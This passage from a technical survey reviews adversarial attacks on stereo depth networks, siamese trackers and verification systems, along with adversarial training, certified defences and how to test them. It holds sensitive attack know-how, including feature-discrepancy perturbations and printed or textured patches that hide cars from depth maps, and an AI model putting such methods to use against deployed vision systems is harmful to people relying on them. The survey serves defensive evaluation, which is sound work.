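The table gives the share of pixels whose disparity is off by more than 3 pixels and by more than 5% of the true value. Iterated FGSM is PGD without the random start.

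| Network | No attack | FGSM, $\varepsilon = 0.002$ | FGSM, $\varepsilon = 0.02$ | Iterated FGSM, $\varepsilon = 0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AANet | 1.33% | 4.18% | 42.09% | about 87% |
| DeepPruner | 1.15% | 5.93% | 59.86% | 100% |
| PSMNet | 3.27% | 38.11% | 97.33% | 100% |

Random noise within the same budgets left the error almost unchanged.

The printed update contains an error, but the measured perturbations confirm that the program added up its steps. On PSMNet at $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the total size of the iterated perturbation of the left image was 37% of FGSM's, while a single step would have reached only about a tenth.

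Wong and colleagues were surprised that the attack worked at all. A single photograph is consistent with many scenes, so a network that estimates depth from it has to rely on its training, but two photographs of a well-textured surface determine the depth by geometry. At the smallest budget, FGSM mostly corrupted the depth estimates in areas such as sky and smooth walls, where the images contain little evidence of depth and the network relies on its training. The iterated attacks also corrupted the estimates in textured areas, where plain matching would have found the right depth. The outlines of cars and people often remained, but at the wrong depth.

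An appendix compares perturbing both images with perturbing only the left or only the right. Perturbing one image was enough to fool the networks, though it was less effective than perturbing both. At $\varepsilon = 0.02$ the difference was sometimes very small. FGSM on the left image alone gave PSMNet an error of 96.98%, against 97.33% with both, but FGSM on one image was much weaker against the other two networks. The iterated attacks on one image raised the errors of PSMNet and DeepPruner above 90%.

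When the error is already 97%, a small gap between the one-image and two-image attacks reveals little about the effect of the second perturbation, because almost no correct pixels remain. The comparison is informative only at smaller budgets or on a network that still gets many pixels right, and in both cases perturbing both images did clearly more damage. The budget applied to each image separately, so the two-image attack was allowed twice as much total change.

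Perturbations made for one network had less effect on another, and iterated perturbations usually transferred less well than those from FGSM, which takes a single step. On PSMNet, FGSM perturbations made for DeepPruner caused an error of 55.47%, but iterated ones caused only 31.20%. Perturbations made for the other networks affected AANet least, with an error of 8.46% or less under the iterated attack. Wong and colleagues attribute AANet's general robustness to its explicit matching, which is plausible, but the three networks also differ in other ways. AANet's perturbations transferred best on KITTI 2015, but PSMNet's generally did on KITTI 2012, so neither result is strong evidence of a general ranking.

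The iterated attack added about 30 seconds per pair on the hardware of the time, too slow for a moving car. Wong and colleagues considered the attack impractical and were more interested in using it for training. After they fine-tuned PSMNet on FGSM perturbations at $\varepsilon = 0.02$, its error on the original perturbations fell from 97.33% to 2.74%. New FGSM perturbations, computed for the fine-tuned network, raised the error to 13.84%.

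Their perturbation budgets were still in use in 2025, when *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* tested a defence for PSMNet's encoder against FGSM and iterated FGSM at the same four values of $\varepsilon$.

### Driving the features apart

All of these attacks work backwards from the final disparity map. Wang, Hui and colleagues (2024), in *Left-right Discrepancy for Adversarial Attack on Stereo Networks*, aimed at the shared encoder instead. A point at column $u$ and row $v$ of the left image appears at column $u - d$ of the right image, so the features at those two positions describe the same piece of the scene. The attack makes them as different as it can by raising

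$$\ell_w = 1 - \cos\big(F_L(u, v),\; F_R(u - d, v)\big),$$

where $F_L$ and $F_R$ are the left and right features at some chosen layer. To line up the two grids, the program shifts the right-hand features by the true disparity, or by the network's own prediction for the clean images. (The printed formula adds the disparity where the text subtracts it. With positive disparities, that would compare features from unrelated places.) This is a dodging attack on a genuine pair, carried out at every position of the image at once.

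The full method adds $\ell_w$ to the usual loss on the disparity map. Wang and colleagues tested it on AANet, DeepPruner and CREStereo, a later network that refines its estimate from coarse to fine. They also tried $\ell_w$ alone at three depths in each network. Both experiments measured the share of wrong pixels on KITTI 2015 after a single step.

| Network | No attack | Disparity loss only | Shallow features only | Both losses |
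|---|---|---|---|---|
| AANet | 1.11% | 34.36% | 27.95% | 65.41% |
| DeepPruner | 1.13% | 56.76% | 29.34% | 51.62% |
| CREStereo | 2.92% | 7.80% | 18.45% | 14.33% |

Attacking the features alone was weaker than attacking the output alone on two networks and stronger on the third. Compared with attacking the output alone, attacking both nearly doubled the damage on AANet but spoiled slightly fewer pixels on DeepPruner. A tester would have to run all three attacks to find the worst case.

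With many steps, the combined loss did at least as well everywhere. It raised CREStereo's average error from 26 pixels to 84, the 219% increase that Wang and colleagues highlight, and AANet's from 48 to 164. DeepPruner's error was already 179 pixels and stayed there. The share of wrong pixels grew less, from 82.77% to 93.68% on CREStereo and from 82.77% to 99.47% on AANet, though the identical starting figures may be a copying error. The original attack had already made most pixels wrong, so much of the increase in average error came from making those pixels' errors larger.

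Wang and colleagues assume that the less alike the left and right features are, the larger the error. Their results mostly support this within a single network, where attacking the shallowest layer lowered the similarity most and usually did the most harm. The assumption doesn't hold across networks. Average similarity fell by 29% in CREStereo and by only 10% in AANet, yet CREStereo made far fewer errors in the one-step test, apparently because its later stages correct much of the damage.

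The loss also works without the target network's gradients. Wang and colleagues computed perturbations on ResNet-18, an ordinary image classifier, by making its features for the two photographs less similar. They report that these perturbations raised the share of wrong pixels by about 500% on AANet and DeepPruner and by 79% on CREStereo. Because the original errors were very low, these increases amount to roughly 7%, 7% and 5% of pixels. The attacker also needs the disparity to line up the features, and without a stereo network must get it from another source, such as a laser scanner.

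### When both cameras see the same object

An attacker who perturbs each image separately must be able to edit the files between the cameras and the network. An attacker who can only put a sticker on a wall changes both images together, because both cameras capture it. Results differ considerably in work from 2025 that applies this restriction.

Liu and colleagues optimised printed patches that appear at corresponding positions in the two images. Such a patch resembles the shared perturbation of the previous section, except that its second copy is shifted by the disparity. Each pixel of the patch receives a gradient from both views, and the two gradients may partly cancel. They made four patches for each of nine networks, each aimed at a different stage of the matching. Their attack on the first stage lowers the similarity of the left and right features, much as Wang and colleagues' loss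 does.

Most of the patches worked well on the network they were made for, and those aimed at later stages generally did best. The patches hardly worked on other networks. Testing each of the nine networks' patches on the other eight networks gives 72 transfer tests. The patch aimed at the encoder spoiled less than 10% of the pixels it covered in 61 of these tests, and the patches aimed at the last two stages did so in all 72. Patches that attacked features transferred slightly better than those that attacked the output, but much less well than expected from the earlier results on separately perturbed images.

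Liu and colleagues then searched about 44,000 combinations of shape, colour, texture and other simple attributes without using gradients. The most effective patches tended to have sharp, repeated blocks with many holes. Repetition gives the network several equally good matches for each part of the pattern, so the attack can add false matches without destroying the true one. These patterns spoiled at least 10% of the pixels in all 72 transfer tests. On a real road, at 4 to 6 metres, a pattern patch spoiled 67% of its own area, while a gradient-made patch spoiled 7%. Gradient attacks were therefore a poor guide to the damage an outsider could do to these networks with a printed patch.

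Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale*, covered a whole simulated car with one optimised texture. A renderer draws the car as each camera would see it, and the attack backpropagates through both images into the texture. The attack aims to make the car's estimated depth match its surroundings, so that the car disappears from the depth map. Across five networks, the study's blending error (lower means better hidden) was 0.57 to 0.79 for an ordinary car and 0.06 to 0.08 for the textured car. Two earlier patch attacks, applied to the same three-dimensional cars, reduced the error only to between 0.41 and 0.61.

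Zhao and colleagues blame the earlier methods' assumption that the right view is a shifted copy of the left, which fails for a curved object seen from two positions. But the full texture also covers much more of the car than a patch does, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of correct geometry.

Agnihotri, Ansari and colleagues (2025) built *DispBench*, which they describe as the first robustness benchmark for disparity estimation. It includes five gradient attacks and 15 kinds of ordinary image damage, and their main results concern the ordinary damage. Two newer transformer networks were more accurate than two older convolutional ones on clean images but less accurate in simulated snow, frost and fog. Added noise raised average errors to as much as 100 pixels. Wong and colleagues found noise harmless only because they kept it within the tiny limits they set for their attacks.

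### Templates and search images

An object tracker follows one object through a video. A siamese tracker crops the object from the first frame to make a template, and in each later frame crops a larger search image around where it last found the object. The shared encoder processes both. The tracker then slides the template's features across those of the search image and takes the position with the strongest response as the object's estimated location.

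The two branches share weights, but their inputs have very different roles. In the basic design the template stays fixed, so a single change to it affects every later frame. A change to a search image directly affects only that frame, although a wrong estimate of the target's position also shifts where the tracker searches next.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple and Strong Baseline for Universal Targeted Attacks*, perturbed both inputs to make the tracker SiamFC++ follow a false target along a path they chose. One perturbation covers the whole template. A second, small one is added to every search image at the false target's position. They trained the two together on a large collection of images and videos, updating each by the sign of its gradient. They then added the same two patterns to videos not used in training, without computing any more gradients.

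The search pattern usually sits in the background and leaves the real object untouched, so a clean template would still produce a strong response at the object. The template pattern weakens that response and strengthens the response at the false target. The template pattern therefore pushes a genuine pair apart, while both patterns pull an impostor pair together.

Li and colleagues tested each half of the attack on 180 videos. The table gives the average overlap between the tracker's box and the real or false target, where 1 is a perfect fit. The box of a tracker unaffected by the attack still overlaps the false target by about 0.14, because the false target is right beside the real one.

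| Perturbed input | Overlap with real target | Overlap with false target |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.760 | about 0.14 |
| Template only | 0.510 | 0.156 |
| Search image only | 0.714 | 0.160 |
| Both | 0.153 | 0.840 |

Neither pattern could steer the tracker alone. Separately, they reduced overlap with the real target by 0.250 and 0.046, which together is less than half of the 0.607 lost when both were present. Under a linear approximation the two effects would add, so these perturbations are well outside the range where that approximation holds.

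But the table exaggerates how much the attacker needs both inputs, because each perturbation was optimised jointly with the other and depends on it. When Li and colleagues trained a patch for the search image and left the template clean, the overlap with the false target reached 0.78 and the overlap with the real one fell to 0.23. That patch had no limit on its visibility, so comparing it with the joint attack isn't fair either. Still, removing one perturbation from a finished two-input attack clearly doesn't measure the best one-input attack, so a tester has to optimise the one-input attack from scratch.

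Other results also suggest that an attack can make a tracker lose its object without altering the template. Li and colleagues cite an attack by Nakka and Salzmann that computes one perturbation from the template and adds it only to the search images. It lowered the precision of another tracker, SiamRPN++, from 0.910 to 0.080, while the two-input attack lowered that of SiamFC++ from 0.861 to 0.092. Precision here is the share of frames in which the centre of the tracker's box is within 20 pixels of the true centre.

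The joint attack was also fairly visible. Li and colleagues penalised large perturbations but set no fixed limit on their size. Structural similarity, where 1 means identical, was 0.79 for the altered template and 0.56 for the altered patch of the search image.

### From pixels and boxes to match decisions

The error rates in this section don't show how often an attack would succeed against a verification system. A stereo network picks the best of many candidates, so a small change in similarity can change its choice when two candidates have close scores. Suppose the true partner of a patch has a similarity of 0.90 and a wrong one has 0.85. Lowering the first to 0.84 changes the disparity, perhaps by many pixels. A verification system with a threshold of 0.5 would still call both matches.

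In stereo matching and tracking, too, the best two-input attack is at least as strong as the best one-input attack when each image has its own budget, because the attacker can leave one image unchanged. A second perturbation can still add little when a one-input attack almost always succeeds. In Rodriguez Chivata and colleagues' face experiment, a one-input attack with an $\ell_2$ budget of 2.0 succeeded on at least 99% of FaceNet pairs, so perturbing the second image could have raised the success rate by at most one percentage point at that budget, however much it helped at smaller ones.

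In verification, an enrolled photograph plays a role similar to the template's, since it is entered once and used in every later comparison. An attacker who can alter it needs a perturbation that works against photographs nobody has taken yet. Li and colleagues' results suggest that training on many examples can produce such a perturbation, at least when it is allowed to be visible.

*CosPGD* (Agnihotri and Keuper, 2023) weights each pixel's loss by the cosine similarity between its prediction and the truth, so that PGD concentrates on pixels that are still right. This only makes sense for outputs with many parts, not for a single match score. It is also puzzling for disparity, which has one number per pixel where optical flow has two, because the cosine similarity between two positive numbers is always 1. Taken literally, the formula would give every pixel the same weight, so the advantage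 over PGD that Agnihotri and Keuper report for disparity must have another source, such as the step size or the way the program groups pixels into vectors.

Attacks on features carry over to siamese networks in a more limited way. When a network's score is the distance between two embeddings, pushing the final features apart is the same as the ordinary attack, so only an attack on earlier layers would be new. A network with a learned comparison, like the one by Koch and colleagues, is a more promising target because the distance between the embeddings still has a gradient when the sigmoid saturates. However, the learned weights may ignore some coordinates, and an attack on the plain distance would use part of its perturbation budget to change them.

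## Training pair models to resist attack

Adversarial training is the standard way to make a network resist gradient attacks. At each training step, the program attacks the network and then adjusts the weights so that the network does better on the attacked images. For a classifier, Mądry and colleagues wrote the procedure as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big] .$$

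The maximisation inside the brackets is the attack, and the minimisation outside is ordinary training. The program can attack each image separately because its loss depends only on that image and its label. A siamese network's loss comes from comparing images, so the attack on one image depends on the images it is compared with.

### The loss depends on the rest of the batch

Training programs process images in small groups called batches. Panum and colleagues used batches of 112 images, with exactly two from each class in the batch. Each image therefore belongs to one genuine pair and 110 impostor pairs, and perturbing it changes the distance in all 111.

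The most harmful perturbation to an image depends on what else is in the batch. Suppose an image's embedding is the single number 0, its genuine partner is at −0.2, and the attacker can move the embedding by 0.1 in either direction. With the contrastive loss, a margin of 1 and an impostor at 0.5, the two pairs have a combined loss of 0.145. Moving the embedding right raises the loss to 0.225, and moving it left lowers it to 0.085. If the impostor is at −0.5 instead, the attacker's best direction reverses, because moving left raises the loss to 0.185 and moving right lowers it to 0.125.

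Selecting pairs is also difficult. Most impostor pairs are already far apart and contribute little to training, so programs select the pairs or triplets that still produce a useful gradient, often by comparing distances between embeddings. A perturbation changes those distances, so pairs chosen before the attack may be poor choices after it. Panum and colleagues add that these losses are sensitive to noisy images, which can lead training to a bad solution, and an adversarial perturbation is a kind of noise.

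### Three training objectives

Panum and colleagues describe three ways to combine the attack with a loss on pairs or triplets. In the formulas below, $\ell(x_i, x_j)$ is the loss for one pair, and $W$ denotes the encoder's weights.

**Perturbing every image at once.** Each of the $n$ training images gets its own perturbation, and the attack looks for the set of perturbations that does the most damage in total:

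$$\min_W \; \max_{\lVert\delta_1\rVert \le \varepsilon,\, \dots,\, \lVert\delta_n\rVert \le \varepsilon} \; \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{i,j} \ell(x_i + \delta_i,\; x_j + \delta_j) .$$

One training objective allows both members of every pair to be perturbed, as in a two-input attack. Panum and colleagues rejected this objective because it perturbs the whole dataset at once, while training algorithms work on one batch at a time. It also works poorly with pair selection. A program could apply it to each batch separately, but that would only approximate the full objective.

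**Perturbing one chosen member.** The maximisation moves inside the sum, so the program solves a small problem for each pair:

$$\min_W \; \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{i,j} \; \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} \ell(x_i,\; x_j + \delta) .$$

When a pair model is trained against a one-input attack, the same image can receive a different perturbation in each pair it belongs to. Training on triplets requires choosing which image to perturb: the anchor, the positive (the other image from the anchor's class) or the negative (the image from a different class).

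**Penalising movement.** The program computes the usual loss on clean images and adds a penalty for how far an attack can move each embedding from its clean position:

$$\min_W \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_i \Big[ \frac{1}{n} \sum_j \ell(x_i, x_j) \;+\; \lambda \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} d_W(x_i + \delta,\; x_i) \Big] .$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Like the Self Metric Attack, the attack in the penalty has to start from a noisy copy.

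Although this attack perturbs only one image at a time, the penalty is also relevant to two-input attacks. As with the Lipschitz bound, if no embedding can move by more than $\rho$, the distance between two embeddings changes by at most $\rho$ when one image is perturbed and $2\rho$ when both are. But training only reduces the movement that the attack finds on the training images, so it doesn't guarantee any particular $\rho$ for new images.

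### Why they perturbed the positive

In their experiments, Panum and colleagues perturbed only the positive. This changes its distance from the anchor but does not change the anchor's distances to negatives. Training can become unstable if the distances to negatives become too small.

The drawback is that the network trains against dodging attacks but never against impersonation, in which an image is altered to look like a different class. Dodging is the attack that matters for a phishing detector, because a phisher wants the fake page not to match the real one. Impersonation is the greater threat to a passport gate. The anchor also stays clean, so the network never trains on a pair in which both images are perturbed.

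Adversarial training may still provide some resistance to these other attacks. Panum and colleagues expected it to make the encoder less steep, which would weaken every gradient attack. They trained two encoders on artificial data with only two classes and two-dimensional embeddings, and attacks moved the embeddings much less in the adversarially trained one. This experiment was much simpler than a test of impersonation on photographs.

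### Results on products, birds, cars and web pages

In their main experiments, Panum and colleagues used ResNet-50, a common image network, modified to produce 128-dimensional embeddings of length 1. To save computation, they trained it against attacks that take a single gradient step from a random start, then tested it against five-step PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The test attack pushes each image away from its nearest neighbour of the same class, so it perturbs one input and tests only dodging.

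The table shows how often an image's nearest neighbour belonged to the right class, for networks trained with the contrastive loss. In the first three rows, the test classes did not appear in training.

| Images | Ordinary training, no attack | Ordinary training, PGD | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 71.8% | 0.7% | 66.7% | 53.6% |
| Birds | 59.1% | 3.9% | 58.2% | 20.3% |
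| Cars | 74.0% | 1.4% | 72.1% | 35.7% |
| Web pages | 78.2% | 35.7% | 76.8% | 56.7% |

On products, adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images by 5.1 percentage points and raised accuracy under attack from almost zero to 53.6%. The gain was far smaller on birds, where PGD still removed about two thirds of the correct matches. Adversarial training with the triplet loss instead reached 39.3% on products under the same attack, although the two losses gave nearly the same result on cars.

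Panum and colleagues report that accuracy under attack increased 5 to 76 times, but the larger figure is mostly due to the ordinary network's accuracy being close to zero. The accuracies under attack may also be too high, because PGD with five steps is a fairly weak attack, and Mądry and colleagues' resistant classifier lost more accuracy when the attack took more steps. Panum and colleagues did find that the gains persisted against Carlini and Wagner's attack under an $\ell_2$ budget.

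The web pages come from the dataset for VisualPhishNet, a phishing detector that compares a screenshot of a suspicious page with screenshots of well-known sites. Panum and colleagues found that its accuracy fell from 64.0% on clean screenshots to 42.8% under PGD, although its developers had presented it as robust to adversarial perturbations. The accuracy of an ordinary network trained with the contrastive loss fell from 78.2% to 35.7%. The adversarially trained network was more accurate than VisualPhishNet on both clean and attacked screenshots.

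VisualPhishNet therefore had some resistance, but less than earlier results had suggested, perhaps because those results came from weaker attacks. It is less clear how much of its disadvantage comes from the training method, because its network differs too. It uses an older encoder, VGG16, and unnormalized 512-dimensional embeddings.

### Pairing an image with its perturbed copy

The penalty on movement resembles "Siamese training", which Wang, Gao and Qi proposed for ordinary classifiers several years earlier in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples* (2016). Their program feeds an image to one copy of the classifier and the same image with slight random noise to a second copy that shares its weights. It penalises the Euclidean distance between the two copies' outputs at a middle layer.

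Used alone, this penalty has the same weakness as a contrastive loss without impostor pairs, because a network that gives every image the same output satisfies it. The penalty makes sense as a way to improve a classifier that already works, which is how Wang, Gao and Qi describe it.

On CIFAR10, the method raised accuracy under FGSM from 20.9% to 66.0% when every pixel value could change by 10 out of 255, with no loss on clean images. On MNIST, it raised accuracy only from 91.5% to 92.8%, while adversarial training reached 95.6%. The gain on CIFAR10 is hard to interpret because FGSM was the only attack. Training on noisy copies could flatten the network close to each image, where FGSM computes its one gradient, but leave it steep a little further away, where PGD would reach.

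Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the random noise with a PGD perturbation and added a negative example. In their triplet loss, the anchor is an attacked image, the positive is a clean image of the same class, and the negative is the closest clean image of another class in the batch. They attack the anchor because it appears in both distances of the triplet, so training pulls it towards its own class and pushes it away from the other one. If the positive were attacked instead, training would only pull it towards the anchor.

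They also tried the attacked image as the positive, which can be compared directly with the choice Panum and colleagues made later. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR10 under 20-step PGD, run either once or from 20 random starting points.

| Training | No attack | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 20 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training without a triplet loss | 87.1% | 45.7% | 45.2% |
| Attacked positive | 86.2% | 49.7% | 49.2% |
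| Attacked anchor | 86.2% | 51.6% | 50.0% |
| Attacked anchor, random negative | 81.0% | 49.9% | 45.6% |

Training with an attacked anchor worked slightly better than training with an attacked positive, by about one point in the harder test. Choosing the negative at random made a bigger difference, lowering accuracy by about five points without an attack, by under two points against a single PGD run and by over four against PGD with 20 starts. This fits with how strongly these losses depend on the other images in the batch.

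Mao and colleagues generated the perturbations by attacking the classification loss, because attacking the triplet loss took too much computation. Their results suggest that perturbing the anchor is worth trying in a verification system, but because their networks are classifiers, the results don't measure how well such a system would resist impersonation.

Training an encoder to ignore perturbations can also make it ignore changes that matter. In an invariance attack, a small change alters what an image shows, such as turning one digit into another, but the network's answer stays the same. A siamese network would still match two inputs after one of them had become something else. Ovalle, Czyzycki and Hsieh (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness to Sensitivity and Invariance Attacks with Deep Metric Learning*, tested for this problem in MNIST classifiers, using triplets with a clean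 anchor and a perturbed copy as the positive. Adding such triplets to FGSM training lowered accuracy under invariance attacks from 85.7% to 82.5%. Including examples of invariance attacks in the training raised it to 87.8%. The study is short and preliminary, and accuracy under FGSM was about 99% throughout, so it provides little evidence about resistance to stronger gradient attacks.

### When the attacker can alter every image

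The defences described so far protect a system that compares a new image with a fixed reference. *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Metric Learning* (Ke, 2025) considers clustering, where a program groups unlabelled images by the distances between their embeddings. Clustering uses no stored reference, so an attacker who supplies the images can perturb both members of any pair.

Ke's defence, ensemble adversarial training, uses several encoders:

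1. The program divides the training images into as many parts as there are encoders. Each encoder trains on all the parts except one, and each leaves out a different part, so that the encoders don't all learn the same weaknesses.
2. For each training image, PGD adds up the gradients from all the encoders and looks for a perturbation that moves the image's embedding in every one of them.
3. Each encoder trains on a weighted sum of its loss on clean images and its loss on these shared adversarial images.
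4. At test time, the encoders vote on the answer.

The training loss compares each image with a learned representative of each class, called a proxy. This avoids having to choose partners for an image. Every adversarial image in training carries a perturbation, but PGD computes each one separately by pushing the image away from its own clean embedding. (The printed attack starts exactly at the original image, where a distance has no usable gradient. The attack clearly worked, so the program probably adds noise first.)

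Ke tested the method with 10-step PGD at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, about three times the budget in Panum and colleagues' experiments. The table gives results for MobileNetV2, a small image network. Recall is the percentage of images whose nearest neighbour has the right class. The F1 score measures how well the groups match the true classes, where 100 is a perfect match.

| Training | Birds, recall | Birds, F1 | Cars, recall | Cars, F1 | Clothes, recall | Clothes, F1 |
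|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no attack | 53.3 | 22.7 | 51.4 | 16.2 | 61.0 | 15.0 |
| Ordinary, PGD | 7.2 | 1.7 | 5.5 | 2.0 | 16.3 | 3.4 |
| Adversarial, one encoder, PGD | 18.0 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 4.2 | 38.1 | 8.5 |
| Ensemble, PGD | 24.0 | 4.8 | 22.8 | 5.8 | 43.2 | 10.0 |

The ensemble had the best recall and F1 under attack on all three collections. Ke emphasises the recall, which depends only on the nearest neighbour, but F1 is closer to the clustering problem that motivated the method. On the bird collection, the ensemble's F1 fell from 19.3 without an attack to only about a quarter of that under attack.

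On bird images, three separately trained encoders that voted had a recall of 17.9 under attack, no better than one adversarially trained encoder. Sharing the adversarial images raised recall to 21.5, and dividing the training data raised it to 24.0. The improvement therefore comes from how the encoders train rather than simply from having more of them.

The voting is more questionable. Ke chose it over averaging the embeddings partly because a vote has no gradient, which makes the ensemble harder to attack. An attacker can get around this by summing the encoders' gradients, as the training procedure does. It is also unclear how the vote works in clustering, where the images have no labels and one encoder's "group 3" may be another's "group 7".

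Ke seems to overstate the case in saying that earlier defences, including that of Panum and colleagues, can't protect clustering because their training needs labelled references. Clustering lacks labels only when the system is in use, and Ke's own training images have them. An encoder trained with Panum and colleagues' method could also embed images for clustering, so Ke could have compared the two defences directly.

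The attack used in the test may also be weaker than what an attacker with access to every image could do. If the test perturbs images the way training does, it perturbs each one without regard to its partner. The embeddings of two photographs of the same bird could then move in the same direction and stay close together. A two-input attack would perturb both photographs jointly to push their embeddings apart.

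### Guarantees from a smoothed encoder

Adversarial training gives no assurance against attacks stronger than those used in testing, whereas a certificate proves that no perturbation below a certain size can change the result. *RetrievalGuard* (Wu, Zhang and Huang, 2022) presents what it describes as the first certificate for nearest-neighbour image retrieval. The certificate covers perturbations to the query image, with the reference images held fixed.

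The proof starts from a margin $m_x$, the distance from the query to the nearest wrong-class reference minus the distance to the nearest right-class reference. If the query's embedding moves by less than $m_x/2$, the right class stays nearest, because the distance to the right reference grows by less than $m_x/2$ and the distance to any wrong one shrinks by less than $m_x/2$.

The remaining task is to limit how far an embedding can move. Ordinary networks have a Lipschitz constant, but the bound that comes from multiplying together the limits for all the layers is usually too large to be useful. Networks with specially constrained layers have small constants, but Wu and colleagues consider them hard to train. They use randomized smoothing instead, which works with any encoder $h$ whose embeddings have a limited length. The smoothed embedding is the average over many noisy copies of the image:

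$$g(x) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, \sigma^2 I)} \big[ h(x + z) \big] .$$

Two similar images have similar sets of noisy copies, so their averages must be close. For embeddings of length at most 1, the smoothed encoder has a Lipschitz constant of at most about $0.8/\sigma$ in the $\ell_2$ norm. A slightly sharper version of this limit gives the certified radius

$$r = 2\sigma\, \Phi^{-1}\Big( \frac{1}{2} + \frac{m_x}{8} \Big),$$

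where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function and $m_x$ is the margin under the smoothed encoder. No perturbation of the query with an $\ell_2$ length below $r$ can change the class of its nearest neighbour to a wrong one.

With $\sigma = 0.25$ and a margin of 0.4, the radius is 0.063. More noise gives a larger radius for the same margin but also makes images harder to tell apart. Wu and colleagues found this trade-off when they varied $\sigma$ from 0.1 to 1 on product images. Training the encoder on noisy images improved the results at every noise level.

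The guarantees are small compared with the attacks in this section. The margin can't exceed 2, so even a perfect query has a certified radius of only 1.35 at $\sigma = 1$, where the noise's standard deviation equals the whole range from black to white. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by 0.01 produces a perturbation of $\ell_2$ length 3.9, so the certificate can't cover the full $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.01.

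Computing the average exactly is also impossible, so the program estimates it from 100,000 noisy copies and gives a guarantee with 99% confidence. This took about three minutes per image on the hardware of the time. At $\sigma = 1$, about 4% of images got no certificate because the estimate was too imprecise to prove the margin was positive.

Wu and colleagues don't treat verification or two-input attacks, but the Lipschitz bound for perturbing both inputs applies to their smoothed encoder. At $\sigma = 0.25$, its Lipschitz constant is about 3.2. If a pair's smoothed distance is 0.4 from the threshold, perturbing one image by less than about 0.125 can't change the decision. If both images can change, the same guarantee holds when each perturbation is shorter than about 0.063. The system would need to smooth the stored reference as well as the new image, and reset its threshold using the smoothed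 distances.

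## How to test a defence that compares inputs

Panum and colleagues trained and tested their encoders against dodging attacks, so their results don't show how well the encoders resist impersonation. An attacker may change the first input, the second or both, in either a genuine or an impostor pair. That makes six cases, and a defence can do well in one and badly in another.

### The six cases

In the table, the first input is the one somebody submits and the second is the stored reference.

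| Input changed | Genuine pair, attack causes a false rejection | Impostor pair, attack causes a false acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| First | A phishing page avoids matching the real login page | A traveller matches somebody else's passport photograph |
| Second | Someone tampers with a stored photograph so that its owner no longer matches | An accomplice enrols a photograph altered to match another person as well |
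| Both | A sender makes two near-copies of one image look unrelated | An accomplice enrols an altered photograph, and another person later submits an altered one to match it |

The threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change, determines which cases a test has to cover. If a passport office takes the reference photograph itself, only the top row applies. In *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, Kilany and Mahfouz define both dodging and impersonation with the perturbation on the probe, the newly submitted image, so their definitions also fall in that row.

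Which column matters depends on how the system is used. A traveller rarely gains anything by failing to match their own passport, but someone on a watchlist gains by failing to match their entry on it. If the same encoder serves both the passport gate and the watchlist, the test needs both columns.

The middle row is still useful when neither input is a reference, as with two ballot marks. If the tester puts the two images of each pair in random order, attacks on the first and attacks on the second should succeed about equally often overall. The two attacks can still have different results on the same pair, because the encoder may be steeper around one image than around the other. If the attacker can choose which image to alter, a pair counts as broken when either attack works.

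### Thresholds, pairs and budgets

The tester sets the threshold on clean validation pairs, using people who don't appear in the test, and keeps it fixed during the attacks. A defence that changes the scores needs its own threshold, set with the defence switched on and at the same false acceptance rate as the undefended system. Using the undefended system's threshold for both can make the comparison misleading. For example, subtracting 0.1 from every cosine similarity would make impersonation harder and dodging easier without adding any resistance to perturbations.

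The test should also use the same false acceptance rate as the real system will, because a stricter threshold can more than double the success of a dodging attack, as Rodriguez Chivata and colleagues found.

Attacks should start from pairs that the system decides correctly, as Mahmoudifar's did. This leaves out the system's ordinary mistakes, so the tester has to report those too. If the clean error rate is $e$ and the attack reverses a share $a$ of the correct decisions, the error rate under attack is about

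$$e + (1 - e)\,a ,$$

assuming that the attacker leaves the existing mistakes in place. With $e = 0.40$ and $a = 0.05$, the attack looks harmless, but the system gets 43% of pairs wrong.

A poor encoder can make a defence look stronger than it is, because it may classify only the easy pairs correctly, and those may also be the hardest to attack. The fairest way to compare two defences is to test them on the pairs that both systems classify correctly and to report each system's clean error rate.

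A budget should specify the norm, the pixel scale, the image size and whether the limit applies to each image or to the pair. At every budget, the tester should report false acceptances and false rejections separately, because a defence can fail on one and still have a good average. The number of pairs limits what a good result can prove. If an attack fails on all of 200 independent impostor pairs, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. Pairs that share people or photographs aren't fully independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

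### Checks for a weak attack

A low success rate can mean that the defence works or that the attack doesn't. Several cheap checks help to tell which.

At equal budgets per image, the best two-input attack can't be worse than the best one-input attack, because the attacker can leave one image unchanged. The same is true if the two images share an $\ell_2$ budget as large as the one-input budget, but not if the tester gives each image half of that budget. Testers should compare the attacks on each pair, since similar overall success rates can hide failures. If a one-input attack succeeds on a pair and the two-input attack fails, the two-input search has missed a solution. The fix is to start an extra two-input run from the successful one-input perturbation, with the other image initially unchanged, and keep the best result found.

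The FGSM image lies within the budget that PGD searches, so a well-run PGD attack should succeed at least about as often as FGSM. Guo and colleagues' results on genuine signatures fail this check badly. A white-box attack should also do at least as well as perturbations borrowed from another network. If the borrowed ones do better, the tested network's gradient is probably a poor guide for the search.

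**Large budgets.** The attack's success rate should approach 100% as $\varepsilon$ grows. For an impostor pair, the attack must succeed once $\varepsilon$ reaches the largest pixel difference between the two images, because the attacker can then make one an exact copy of the other, which reduces the distance to zero. Half that budget is enough if both images can change. For a genuine pair, a large enough budget lets the attacker replace the photograph with one of somebody else. If the success rate levels off at 70%, there is a problem in the attack, however strong the defence is.

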